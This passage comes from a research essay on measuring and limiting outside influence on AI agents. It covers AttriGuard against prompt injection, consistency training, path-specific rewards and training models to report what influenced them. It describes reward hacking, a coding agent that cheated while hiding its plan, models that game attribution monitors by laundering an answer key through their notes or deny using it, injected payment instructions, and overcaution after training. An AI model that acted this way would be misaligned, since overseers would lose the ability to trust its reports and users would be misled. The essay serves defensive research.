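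Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit among spans by averaging how much each span adds over every order in which the spans could arrive. The second email adds 88 points if it comes before the fourth and nothing if it comes after, so each email gets 44.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Five emails have 32 subsets, but 60 sentences have more than 10¹⁸. Testing only pairs of sentences would still take 1,770 deletions, or 177,000 runs at 100 runs each. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the standard shortcut of sampling random orders and averaging over them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, but in this example those scores would still be zero.

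If the developer already knows which sources are untrusted, deleting them all at once takes much less computation. One comparison then reveals the 88-point difference, however many copies there are. Restoring the emails one at a time shows that either is sufficient on its own.

Measuring influence by deleting sources one at a time would be risky in training. An assistant that can open files could lower an answer key's measured influence by opening two copies of it, because deleting one would leave the other.

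### Using an email's facts but ignoring its commands

A developer can't simply train total influence down to zero, because an assistant that emails couldn't influence would be useless for handling email. For example, if an email says a meeting has moved to 4pm and the user asks the assistant to update the calendar, the email should determine the new time.

*AttriGuard*, published in March 2026, tries to separate the two kinds of influence by changing the comparison. It keeps the tool results but rewrites them so that they contain the same facts and read less like commands. By default, a language model does this by turning structured data that looks like a tool call into ordinary sentences, and instructions into descriptions. For example, an order to forward a file becomes a statement that the text contains a request to forward it.

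Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the agent again on the rewritten results. If the second run proposes the same call, the call goes ahead. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call. The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose useful information. When the researchers made an agent work only from rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

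On AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test CausalArmor, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks to zero for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The strongest attack had succeeded 33.0% of the time against an undefended Gemini. With AttriGuard, Llama completed 54.4% of harmless tasks instead of 59.8%, while Gemini completed more than before. Gemini's average task time rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds.

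The researchers also let an attacker who knew the defense try 200 times on each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. Three other defenses on Gemini failed in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard tried to get the agent to visit a certain website, and the injected text had shrunk to a hint that more information was available there, which survives the rewriting because it reads as a fact.

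AttriGuard is only a partial regeneration test, because the second run keeps the agent's earlier actions, including any reasoning it wrote. Keeping them is meant to prevent false alarms, since two free runs drift apart for harmless reasons. But if the agent has already written "pay account 4471 to unlock the file" in its notes, the plan is still there in the second run, and the agent may well still make the payment. Training an agent to pass this check would reward it for adopting the attacker's plan in its notes before making the tool call.

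### Blocking legitimate tool use

Even without such training, AttriGuard can be poor at distinguishing authorized actions from unauthorized ones. Ahad and colleagues tested it in August 2026 on their matched cases, such as payments to Alice and to Mallory. It blocked 47.1% of authorized calls and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. With only 24 underlying cases, the difference could be chance, but a good defense should block far more unauthorized calls than authorized ones, and there was no sign of that.

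The main problem was that a call skips the judge if it exactly matches one from the second run. This happened for 57.5% of unauthorized calls and only 29.2% of authorized ones. The judge rejected 85% of the unauthorized calls it did review and 66% of the authorized ones.

Ahad and colleagues constructed these cases to isolate a weakness, so the percentages don't estimate how often AttriGuard fails in practice. They also ran complete tasks, where the defense did better. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized result occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. Agents went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorized one.

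Agents also often depend on tools for legitimate reasons. In harmless benchmark tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% of those where the agent had to look it up. The developer therefore has to specify which influence from tools is forbidden, because a better estimate of total influence can't determine that.

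### Training for the same behavior

A more direct approach, consistency training, trains a model to behave the same way with and without a cue that should make no difference, such as a user's guess at the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of it.

In the first, the model answers a clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same answer when the prompt includes the cue. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also resisted users' wrong suggestions slightly more often, 89.2% of the time instead of 86.0%. But it became overcautious, answering 73.1% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, down from 98.1%.

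The second version trains the model's internal activity on the prompt with the cue to match its activity on the clean prompt. It worked about as well as the first against sycophancy but was much weaker against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 52.2% of the time. In a related test on a small model, the researchers copied internal activity from the clean prompt into the model's run on the prompt with the cue. Copying it at every layer raised how often the model resisted wrong suggestions from 49% to 86%, while copying it at a single layer raised this only to 65%. BERT similarly got around an attention penalty that covered only its last layer.

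For an assistant with an inbox, the first version would train the model on the malicious email, using as the target the response it gives when the email contains no instruction. The target is the whole response, so the training covers the notes as well as the action. It also doesn't require choosing an attribution score. However, the training includes only clean notes, so the model gets no practice at recovering once an injected instruction has affected what it writes.

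Matching whole responses also has the unwanted effect of teaching the model not to mention the cue, because a clean response never mentions it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way followed the cue on fewer questions, at least for the kind of cue used in training. But when a cue still changed their answers, these models mentioned it much less often than before training.

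Their alternative, rate matching, comes close to training on a regeneration test. The model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it, and a classifier checks each one for a chosen behavior, such as giving the answer that the cue suggests. The reward for a response with the cue is

r = −(p − p₀) × (B − p)

Here p is how often the behavior occurs with the cue, p₀ is how often it occurs without it, and B is 1 if this response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. If the model follows the cue 40% of the time and would give the same answer 5% of the time without it, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, and moving the influence into notes doesn't raise it, because the model writes new notes in every response.

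The researchers trained two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters on one kind of cue and tested them on six. On the five new kinds, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as whole-response training did in the smaller model, and more in the larger one. After rate matching, the models were mostly as likely to mention the cue as before, although the larger model mentioned the trained kind less often. Rate matching needed 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but it required more than 16,000 responses to them.

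A model could still exploit the choice of which behavior to measure. If the classifier checks only whether the payroll file leaves the company, the assistant could follow the email's other instructions. The target rate also matters. Another version of the method moves both rates toward their average, which for 40% and 5% is 22.5%. The two conditions would then match, but the assistant would forward the file from more than a fifth of clean mailboxes. Using the clean mailbox's rate as a fixed target avoids this.

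Invariance also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since an assistant that forwards the file whatever the emails say is perfectly consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method. They argue that consistency training tends to remove bad behavior that appears only under some conditions and to strengthen behavior that is stable across them.

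### Removing a route from the reward

Another option is to change what the model gains from using a route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe agents that could get more reward by manipulating something they should leave alone, such as a user's preferences. The paper's method calculates the agent's reward as if that thing had developed normally, whatever the agent did to it.

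In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the short path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

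This fits the earlier case of the assistant that asks, "Shall I use account 4471?" and treats a quick "yes" as the user's decision. A developer could calculate the reward as if the user had replied without the leading question, so the assistant would gain nothing by asking it. For an answer key, the simplest equivalent is to give task reward only for runs without the key, so that the model gains nothing by using it.

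For effects over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't establish how much of an outcome comes through a particular route, so the developer needs a simulator or extra assumptions. Another problem is that a real user, unlike a model rewriting its notes, can't answer again as if the first question had never been asked.

Removing the incentive for an existing behavior also doesn't by itself stop the behavior. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles, and calculated its reward as if users' preferences had not changed. This slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, removing the incentive to copy answer keys wouldn't stop an assistant that already copies them from using one it came across after training.

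### Training models to report what influenced them

The October 2026 study *Did the Model Use That?* accepts that outside information will influence models and trains them to say when it has. It labels cases with a small regeneration test, in which the model answers a question once with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, and four times without it. If the first answer matches the suggestion and at most one of the four reruns does, the suggestion counts as influential. If the first answer doesn't match the suggestion, or if at least three reruns match it, the suggestion counts as not influential. The study discards the cases in between.

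They then kept the model's reasoning and answer, rewrote only a final line stating what the answer relied on, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before fine-tuning and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. Eleven frontier models without this fine-tuning scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions.

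Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning worked less well. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50. The successful method reached only 0.75 to 0.79 accuracy when two pieces of information conflicted, and it barely improved two of the three main models on notes in the system prompt, a type missing from the training data.

Labels based on only four reruns are noisy. Suppose a suggestion raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 95%. When the model gives that answer, the suggestion is labeled "influential" 31% of the time and "not influential" another 31%. Redundant information is also a problem here, because if two sources are each enough to produce an answer, the training would teach the model to credit neither.

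A model can't make these labels wrong by putting the information in its notes, because each rerun starts without that information. But the training makes influence visible without reducing it. An assistant could keep using the answer key and earn full marks for admitting it. If the developer then penalized each admission, the best strategy would be to use the key and deny it, much as OpenAI's coding agent learned to cheat without describing its plan. The researchers warn that the same labels could teach a model to conceal influence.

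### A direct test for laundering

To find out whether attribution penalties cause laundering, researchers could train models with such a penalty and keep a regeneration test out of training. They could use math problems that a model solves 35% of the time unaided and 95% of the time with an answer key in its working folder. The penalty would be a leave-one-out score, which measures how much removing the key affects the final answer when the notes are held fixed. Training would use this score only as a number.

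The penalty weight should range widely, for example over seven values from 0 to 10. In the earlier arithmetic, laundering gave the highest reward at weights between about 0.06 and 3.5, so testing only one heavy penalty could miss it. The number of random seeds also matters. If a third of training runs discover the route, as in the coin experiment, three seeds would miss it 30% of the time and ten seeds less than 2% of the time.

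After training, the researchers would run each model on 500 new problems, four times with the key and four times without, generating the full response from scratch each time. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be at most about 1.6 percentage points. Seven weights and ten seeds make 70 models and 280,000 runs, a large number but feasible for a small model and short problems. A second test would use a key with wrong answers and count how often the model follows it. An honest model would rarely reach the same wrong answer by chance, but a careful model might use the key and still reject an answer that fails a check.

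The regeneration results must not affect which models the researchers keep or when they stop training. Otherwise, the test becomes part of the selection. They would compare each penalized model with the models trained at zero weight:

| Attribution score | Total influence of the key | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Falls sharply | Stays near 60 points | Laundering |
| Falls sharply | Falls to near zero, and accuracy with the key drops toward 35% | The model stopped using the key |
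| Falls sharply | Falls to near zero, and accuracy without the key rises toward 95% | The model learned to solve the problems |
| Falls sharply | Falls part of the way | A mixture, or laundering on some problems |
| Barely changes | Stays near 60 points | The penalty was too weak |

The comparison with zero penalty weight is essential because a model that already works from its notes could have a low score and high total influence before any penalty. That would show that the monitor has a blind spot, but not that the penalty taught the model to use it. A control group trained with a penalty on an irrelevant file would show whether any extra note-taking was a side effect of penalized training in general.

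The first row of the table also doesn't show which route the influence takes. Researchers could find the route by moving notes from runs with the key into prompts without it, as Macar and colleagues did with hints. If the model still gives the key's answer, the influence passes through the notes. If it doesn't, the model may be using the key as before while the attribution score no longer tracks that use.

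A failure to find laundering would be hard to interpret if the models had never tried copying the key into their notes. The researchers could repeat the experiment after fine-tuning the starting model on a few examples of this copying. If laundering then spread during training, the original models had not discovered it. If it instead disappeared under the penalty, that would be much stronger evidence against the prediction than the first result.
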